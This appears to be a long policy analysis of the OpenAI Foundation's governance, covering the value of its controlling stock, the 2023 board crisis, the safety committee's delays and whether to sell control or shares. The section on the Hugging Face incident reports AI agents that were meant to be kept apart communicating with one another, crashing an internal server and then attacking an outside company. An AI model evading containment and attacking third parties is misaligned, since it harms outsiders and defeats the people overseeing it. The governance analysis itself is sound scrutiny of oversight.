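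Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since a founder may keep extra votes because the business is unusual. Gompers and his co-authors tried to address this with facts that help predict a two-class share structure but shouldn't affect later performance, such as whether the company bore a person's name. The estimates stayed about the same size but became much less certain.

### Whether the findings apply to a charity

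All these studies use the company's market value to measure good control. If the Foundation stopped a dangerous but profitable model, it would knowingly give up some of that value, and a researcher using the same method would count it as a bad controller.

The Foundation's condition for halting a model, *M* > *aD*, has the same form as the condition under which a selfish controller harms shareholders, *b* > *aL*. A controller with a small stake bears little of the loss when it sacrifices the company's value for something else, which is bad if it wants a private jet but good if it wants to prevent a disaster.

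A result in an earlier version of the Gompers paper fits the Foundation's case better. Companies whose insiders had larger economic interests invested more and increased their sales faster, which the three economists took as a sign of more aggressive strategy. Shareholders usually welcome this, but the SSC exists for occasions when aggressive growth is the danger, and a smaller financial stake should help then.

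A charity's directors also have fewer ways to profit from control than a founder, because they can't keep the charity's money. The Danish research on foundation-owned companies found no general loss of performance, but many of those foundations own large stakes.

Directors could still misuse control to protect their own positions. Because the two boards overlap, the Foundation's directors mostly appoint themselves when they choose the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if they put the company first, the Foundation's appointment power would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special votes for the nonprofit partly to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. This resembles the problem Bebchuk and Kastiel describe, and selling shares would make it worse because the directors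 would have even less to lose from poor management.

A Foundation with no shares or warrant would also lose no money if it stopped a harmless model, even though the decision would hurt users and investors. With a 5% stake, it would still lose $2.5 billion on a $50 billion mistake, or 60 times what it gave away in 2025.

### How staff wealth defeated the board in 2023

OpenAI has already had a controller with very little equity. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board governed the whole business, but according to press reports at the time the nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity, along with its claim on profits above the investors' caps. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company had become worthless, the nonprofit would have lost equity worth about $1.7 billion, and everyone else would have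 lost about $84 billion.

On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman. They had the legal power to do so, and the nonprofit had little equity at risk. But within days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated him and stepped down, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive publicly offered to hire them all. Altman returned on 22 November, and Adam D'Angelo was the only old board member who stayed on.

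The tender offer gave staff a strong reason to want a quick reversal. Many held most of their wealth in shares they were about to sell for the first time in months, and the buyers could have walked away from a company in chaos. Microsoft's job offer made the threat to resign believable, because staff could leave without losing their salaries. The board could keep legal control of OpenAI but could not make anyone work there, and without its researchers OpenAI would have had little value to investors or to the mission.

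Money was only part of the reason staff opposed Altman's dismissal. Many were loyal to him, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. A law firm's review in March 2024 concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Staff might accept a delay of a few weeks more readily than the dismissal, especially if the SSC could show them the test results behind it.

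OpenAI's staff depend less on a single sale now, since they have sold about $16 billion of shares over the years. But many are presumably waiting for the company's planned 2027 listing. A safety decision that postponed it could set off a similar revolt, whether the Foundation owned 22% of the company or none. Regular buybacks would lower that risk by letting staff sell some shares before the listing.

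Future investors can put pressure on the company too. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which is so high that the companies must keep raising funds. If she is right, changing the Foundation's stake would make little difference, because the company would need new investment either way.

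### The committee's record of delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. He added that it had asked for more data before its final review "many other times", which also delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best available evidence that the committee's control works in practice, and the Foundation owned more than a fifth of the company throughout. But short delays may cost very little. If one lowered OpenAI's value by 0.1%, the Foundation would lose about $190 million at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, far less than in the $50 billion example. Kolter's testimony did not establish how long the delays lasted or how serious the risks were. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee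 has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse.

OpenAI has also held back models for reasons that had no known connection to the committee. In August 2026 it paused a significant number of training and evaluation workloads for its Astra models until they met stricter security requirements. In September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

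These decisions count against Lévesque's claim that money always wins, although a company preparing to list also has commercial reasons to avoid another scandal. About six weeks after the September delay, investors bought shares at a price roughly 45% higher than in March. OpenAI had hoped for more, so the delay may have lowered the price somewhat, but it did not make the price collapse.

### The Hugging Face incident

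The committee's role in the weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is still unknown. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, includes several moments when OpenAI could have stopped the tests:

- From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating with one another. A team noticed that month but did not understand the significance.
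- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. If nobody had told the SSC about the earlier problems, its sources of information were inadequate. If it did know, it let the tests continue or failed to stop them. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is appropriate, but it doesn't show what the committee did before July. By mid-September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a question about his views, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

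Nothing published so far suggests that the Foundation's financial stake affected these decisions. Employees made them during testing, probably without thinking about the Foundation's grants. A smaller stake would have helped only if the committee had known about the tests and hesitated to stop them because of the cost.

The committee depends on the company's safety staff to find and report problems. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure, says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, including the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If OpenAI did reorganise the team, the committee would need to know who now gives it the same information.

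California's attorney general is investigating the incident. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. These investigations may show what the SSC knew.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The 2025 agreements required the Foundation to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board by late October 2026, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Kolter was the first such director. In July the Foundation added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but both also joined the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointment to the possible listing in 2027.

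The Foundation met the requirement on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

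Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. His appointment is an improvement because he understands the technical risks and has said publicly that OpenAI's efforts may fall short.

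But two directors can't control the Foundation's 11-person board, and the other nine make up the company's entire board. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace the company's directors, they would need four of those nine to vote with them. If the nine wanted to surrender the Class N stock, they could outvote the other two.

The SSC is more evenly split. In late 2025 it had four members, three of whom also sat on the company's board. If those three have stayed, Christiano's arrival means the committee has three members who sit on the company's board and two, Christiano and Kolter, who don't. Those two would need only one more vote to halt a release.

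Some directors also have their own business interests. In September, Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors, out of ten at the time, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds customer service software with OpenAI's models. Vélez's and Vince's banks are OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

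The formula *aD* doesn't account for these ties. The Foundation's loss depends on its own stake, but directors cast the votes, and selling the Foundation's shares doesn't change the directors' other holdings. A director whose company relies on OpenAI's models may want the next model released quickly even if the Foundation has sold every share. That director also has a reason to want the model to be safe, so a business tie doesn't show how a director will vote.

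The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company meets the requirement if independence means not being an employee or manager. It might not meet the requirement under a stricter definition that excluded directors with significant business ties.

### Staff, and the missing mission report

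The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. By September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive and no known staff to help the committee. When lawyers asked Taylor in May whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". The SSC needs people who can check what the company's researchers tell it, though the Foundation doesn't need its own research laboratory.

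This would be cheap to fix. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. The Foundation could pay for them by selling 0.0008% of the company at the November price, which would have no noticeable effect on its votes.

Outsiders can confirm very little about how the Foundation uses its control. In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the 2025 agreements and rated OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because no public information suggested otherwise. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three, including the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. Two others were not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them.

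The other was the company's first public report on its progress towards the mission. Delaware law normally requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its shareholders, every two years, but the agreements require OpenAI to publish a report at least annually. If the first year began with the recapitalization, the report was due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. It might argue that the year should follow its financial calendar, so the report could still be on time.

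Not For Private Gain wants the report to say when the SSC has delayed models, what resources it has, and when it learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack. The attorneys general may already know some of this, because OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The memorandum with the California Attorney General makes the state's decision not to oppose the recapitalization "contingent upon the accuracy" of what OpenAI told the state. If the investigation found that OpenAI had misdescribed the committee's role, the state could argue that it could reopen the whole agreement.

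## What control is worth in money, and whether the Foundation should sell it

The Foundation could sell its ordinary shares or its Class N stock. The ordinary shares were worth about $275 billion at the November 2026 price, and the Foundation would still control the company's board after selling them. The Class N stock has no known claim on profits, so anyone who paid the Foundation to give it up would be paying only for control. In an international sample of listed companies, control was worth 14% of the company's value on average. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $119 billion.

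### Two different sales

Most arguments about whether the charity should "sell OpenAI" date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares in return. Since the October 2025 recapitalization, the Foundation's control has come from its Class N stock, which is separate from the shares it can sell for money. It can sell shares every year without giving up control, and it could also surrender the Class N stock while keeping all its shares.

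The terms for transferring the Class N stock are not public, so it is unclear whether the Foundation could sell it to an outsider. More likely, the Foundation's board would give up the stock, as the California agreement allows, and the company would pay the Foundation in new shares. Those shares would dilute the ones the Foundation already holds, so it would bear part of the cost. If the company is valued at $852 billion, a payment worth $119 billion would leave the Foundation about $93 billion richer.

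### How investors pay for control

Economists can estimate the price of control by comparing what a buyer pays for a controlling block of shares with the price of the same shares on the stock exchange. In January 1999, for example, the Ofer Brothers investment company bought 53% of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share. The shares traded at 363 shekels after the announcement, so the buyers had paid 40% extra. They paid that premium on only 53% of the shares, which means control was worth about 21% of the whole company. If a buyer acquires a fraction *f* of the shares at price *P*, and the market price afterwards is *Q*, the value of control as a fraction of the company is

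*f* × (*P* − *Q*) / *Q*.

Another method compares the prices of two classes of shares in one company. If a voting share trades at $105 and an otherwise identical non-voting share at $100, investors are paying 5% more for the vote. They pay it mainly because someone may one day need their votes to win control. Nobody can win control of OpenAI with ordinary shares while the Foundation holds Class N stock, so buyers should pay almost nothing extra for the votes on the Foundation's ordinary shares.

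The 14% average comes from *Private benefits of control*, by Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004), which applied the first method to 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. A negative figure means that buyers paid less than the market price, which is more likely when a company is in financial trouble.

The average gives each country equal weight, however many sales it had. Dyck and Zingales (2002) got 10% when they weighted each of the 412 sales in their working paper equally. American sales averaged 1.8%, or 3.5% after an adjustment for sellers' bargaining power.

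| Estimate | Share of the company's value | For a company worth $852 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, the highest | 65% | $554 billion |
| Average of 39 countries | 14% | $119 billion |
| Average of all sales | 10% | $85 billion |
| United States, adjusted | 3.5% | $30 billion |
| United States, unadjusted | 1.8% | $15 billion |

OpenAI is a Delaware company, so the American figures are probably a better guide than the average. Control is worth less where the law protects small shareholders well, because the controller can take less from them. Control may also be worth less now than in the 1990s. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, used sales from 1999 to 2007 and found that its value had fallen significantly.

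Commentators on OpenAI have often used higher figures. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* put the typical control premium at 20–30% and the maximum at 70%. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, the nonprofit's control would be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. Premiums of this size are common in takeovers of whole companies, but they also include the value of improvements the buyer expects to make, so they overstate the price of control alone.

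### Why a safety veto is a different good

Dyck and Zingales measured the private benefits of control, which are gains that the controller doesn't share with other shareholders. A controller might have the company buy supplies at a slightly inflated price from another business the controller owns, or might take for itself a business opportunity the company discovered. Buyers pay extra for control because it gives them the chance to do such things.

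A charity's directors can't legally keep gains like these. The Foundation's control is valuable to its mission because a committee can stop a dangerous release. Most of that benefit would go to the public, which doesn't bid for controlling blocks.

Investors would pay to end the Foundation's control if they expected that control to cost them money. They would base their offer on the profits they expected from models the Foundation might delay or stop, and would leave out most of the harm a delay could prevent. They might offer the most when the Foundation was about to halt a very profitable and very dangerous model, which is when the veto would matter most to the mission.

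There is also a limit to what the other shareholders could pay. Suppose ending the Foundation's control would raise the company's value by 5%, or $62.5 billion at the November price. The Foundation would gain about $13.8 billion of this through its 22% stake without any payment. The other shareholders would gain about $48.8 billion, so they would lose money by paying more than that. The Foundation should refuse even their highest offer if it thinks control does more for the mission than $62.5 billion of grants would.

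### What buyers offered for OpenAI

According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the company was worth $157 billion in late 2024, but valuation experts couldn't say whether it owed the nonprofit closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The nonprofit's tax filing listed no "controlled entities", so the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui inferred that it probably had a right to at most half of future profits. That would have capped its financial claim at $78.5 billion, not counting any payment for control.

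The price under negotiation in January 2025 was much lower. OpenAI was in talks to value the charity at about $30 billion, mostly in shares with the rest in cash, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025). That sum would have paid for both the charity's claim on profits and its control. OpenAI's board had to set the price while it was responsible for both the charity and the business, and a former employee doubted that even "a true arms-length process could resolve this conflict".

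On 10 February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times that amount. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) reported that the board's lawyer said the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission, and that a competitor could not decide what was best for it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, agreed that the board could refuse, but said it could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets.

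The bid was a poor measure of the price of control alone, because it would also have bought the nonprofit's claim on future profits, and Musk owned a rival company that might benefit from disrupting OpenAI's plans. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion to a for-profit. Still, the bid made a $30 billion price much harder to defend.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The revised plan also removed the cap on investors' profits, according to Fortune (2025). By September the nonprofit was to receive at least $100 billion of shares (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake*, 2025). The final stake was worth $130 billion.

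| Offer | Payment to the nonprofit | Share of the company's value | Who would have control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, January 2025 | About $30 billion, mostly in shares | 19% of $157 billion | The company's shareholders |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion in cash | 32% of the $300 billion then under discussion | Musk's group |
| Final deal, October 2025 | $130 billion in shares, plus the warrant | 26% of $500 billion | The nonprofit, through the company's board |

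In October the nonprofit received a larger share of the company than in the January proposal, and it also kept control. If OpenAI had priced control consistently, the nonprofit should have received a smaller share in exchange for keeping it. The attorneys general, the rival bid and public criticism probably improved the terms. The 26% is therefore best understood as payment for the nonprofit's old claim on profits, and is little guide to the price of the Class N stock.

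### Whether 26% was a fair payment

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half of the company. He put its loss at more than $250 billion and thought a plausible case could be made for more than $500 billion.

These figures assume that the company was worth much more than investors were paying. Half of a $500 billion company is $250 billion, so a nonprofit that received $130 billion would have lost $120 billion. The loss doubles to about $240 billion if the company was worth $1 trillion, the valuation Mowshowitz mentions for a possible stock market listing. The company passed that valuation in November 2026, but a fair price in 2025 had to allow for the chance that it would fail.

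The fair percentage depends on how much investors could have earned before reaching their caps, and on how uncertain the company's future was. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the caps came to about $272 billion. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui said Microsoft alone could have earned 100 times its investment, or more than $1 trillion. The table shows what the nonprofit's claim would have been worth under each figure, for two companies that would each earn $500 billion on average.

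| The company's future profits | Nonprofit's claim if the caps total $272 billion | Nonprofit's claim if the caps total $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | $228 billion (46%) | Nothing |
| A one-in-four chance of $2 trillion, otherwise nothing | $432 billion (86%) | $250 billion (50%) |

The nonprofit was paid last, so it gained most from a company that would either fail or become enormously valuable. OpenAI's leaders described their company that way. Its president, Greg Brockman, once predicted that if it succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. If so, the Foundation's 26% stake looks low, even with a warrant worth roughly another 5% of the company at the end of 2025.

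OpenAI's best reply is that investors might not have financed the company with the caps in place, so the nonprofit was giving up a large share of value that might never have existed. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps on earlier investments. The arithmetic seems right, but the earlier investors had bargaining power too, because those who joined the late 2024 funding round could demand their money back if the conversion failed.

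The dispute matters for any future sale of control, because nearly the same directors would again be on both sides of the deal. Chan Loui compared OpenAI with American health charities that became for-profit companies. Her colleague Jill Horwitz, who studied those conversions, found that the resulting foundations should have received much more.

### What the Musk trial decided

Musk had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Fortune,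 2026).

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly pointed to the nonprofit's stake, then worth roughly $200 billion, and said the nonprofit was one of the best funded in the world. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos.

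The court did not choose between these accounts, so the verdict leaves open whether 26% was fair and whether a charity like this one may sell control at any price. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If he won on the deadline, a court might have to consider those questions.

### The case for keeping control

The strongest statement against selling control is *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general opposing OpenAI's earlier plan to end nonprofit control. One of its headings is "No sale price can compensate for loss of control". The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the signatories argued that controlling a leading AI company serves this purpose better than any amount of money. They thought the nonprofit could no longer buy as much influence with grants as it already had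 through control.

They asked readers to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project. If it had sold that control in 1943 to pay for other charitable work, it would have abandoned its purpose, however good that work was.

Zingales signed the letter, which concerns what this charity would lose by giving up control. This is consistent with his earlier research, which measured the average price buyers pay for control. The letter's argument applies only to the Class N stock, because the ordinary shares give the Foundation little of its control.

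Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, added that foundations trying to influence AI have found it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars well, and that even this takes years. The OpenAI Foundation's experience so far supports him. It took eight months to commit its first $1 billion, and at that rate its existing stake would last about 180 years. Another $93 billion, probably in shares it couldn't sell quickly, would add little to what it could do this decade.

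OpenAI sees no need to choose between money and control. It has called the new arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", and argues that the Foundation's stake and warrant will grow with the company. This is a reasonable case for keeping the Class N stock but a weaker one for keeping the shares, since their value does nothing for the mission until the Foundation spends some of it.

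Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its parent company. The safety committee's two formal delays are weak evidence against his view.

If Weissman is right, the Foundation would lose little by giving up control, but investors would have little reason to pay for it. A high offer would suggest that they expected the Foundation's control to restrain the company. A captured board would also manage the proceeds poorly. Mowshowitz expected the Foundation to spend much of its money on OpenAI's own services, which would return the money to the company. Selling control would leave the same people in charge of even more money, while more independent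 directors would help the Foundation both restrain the company and manage its money.

The Eyes on OpenAI coalition is also concerned about the Foundation's independence and wants it to diversify. Selling ordinary shares would help, because a Foundation with its own cash and investments would depend less on the company's success.

### The case for trading control for grants

In the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*, Chan Loui asked whether it is better for philanthropy "to take their share of that money and go" or to follow the original purpose. She and Wiblin had earlier discussed the case for taking the money, though both leaned towards thinking control was irreplaceable.

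The argument for selling starts from the board's weakness. A few part-time directors oversee a company in which investors and staff have billions of dollars at stake, and in 2023 the investors and staff prevailed despite the board's legal powers. If the directors can't really steer the company, they could sell their control while it still has a price and, once independent, act as a watchdog or even finance a competitor they thought was safer. Wiblin also noted that safety research had become more expensive and some projects could use tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars for computing.

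This case was stronger in 2024, when the nonprofit had little money and investors were demanding an end to its control. The Foundation now has a large stake that it can gradually sell, so it can fund all of those projects without giving up control. Investors have also put more than $130 billion into the company in 2026, even though the Foundation appoints its board.

The case for selling control would become stronger again if the company ignored an order from the safety committee and the courts refused to enforce it. Even then, the Foundation should first try replacing the company's directors, which would cost it nothing.

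If the Foundation ever sells control, it should do so openly. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* warned that a nonprofit's directors could breach their duties if they lost control by accident, for example by selling too much stock, and would be safer selling it to a buyer who knowingly paid for it. The Class N stock has largely removed the risk of an accidental loss. An open sale would still be better than accepting weaker rights in a new certificate before a listing, for which the Foundation might receive no payment.

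### Selling shares early or holding them

Before the Foundation had any shares to sell, Wiblin argued that it should get cash early, because governance and technical safety work matter most while people can still influence how AGI develops. By the time OpenAI is a mature public company, the technology may be mature too, and far more money will be available for the same work. He thought it would be "totally irresponsible" for the nonprofit to accept only shares it couldn't sell for many years. Davidmanheim, who wants the Foundation to give away tens of billions of dollars a year, reaches a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz thought $25 billion could achieve a lot if the Foundation spent it soon, but much less if it kept the money as an endowment and spent it slowly.

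Wiblin also pointed out that the nonprofit could strengthen its control by selling 1% of the company and using the cash to hire its own experts. At the November price, 1% is worth $12.5 billion, far more than the Foundation would need to staff its safety committee properly. He suspected that the company and its investors would not welcome a controlling charity with its own staff and opinions.

The main reason to hold the shares is that they may keep rising. If they gained 15% a year, $1 billion of shares would grow to about $2 billion in five years, so a grant funded by selling them now would have to do about twice as much good per dollar as one made in 2031 to make up for the lost growth.

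Mowshowitz has a different concern, that giving up financial rights tends to lead to giving up control rights. The risk is political, since the Class N rights don't depend on the size of the stake. Investors might find it easier to demand an end to the Foundation's control if it owned 2% of the company instead of 22%. But a $25 billion sale would leave it with about 20%, still one of the largest holdings.

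The Foundation should therefore keep its Class N stock and start selling ordinary shares. It should sell them as fast as it can make good grants with the money, plus any more it needs to sell to diversify. It should first fund research that would help the safety committee judge the next few models, because that research will be worth little once the company has released them. Some medical research can wait longer.
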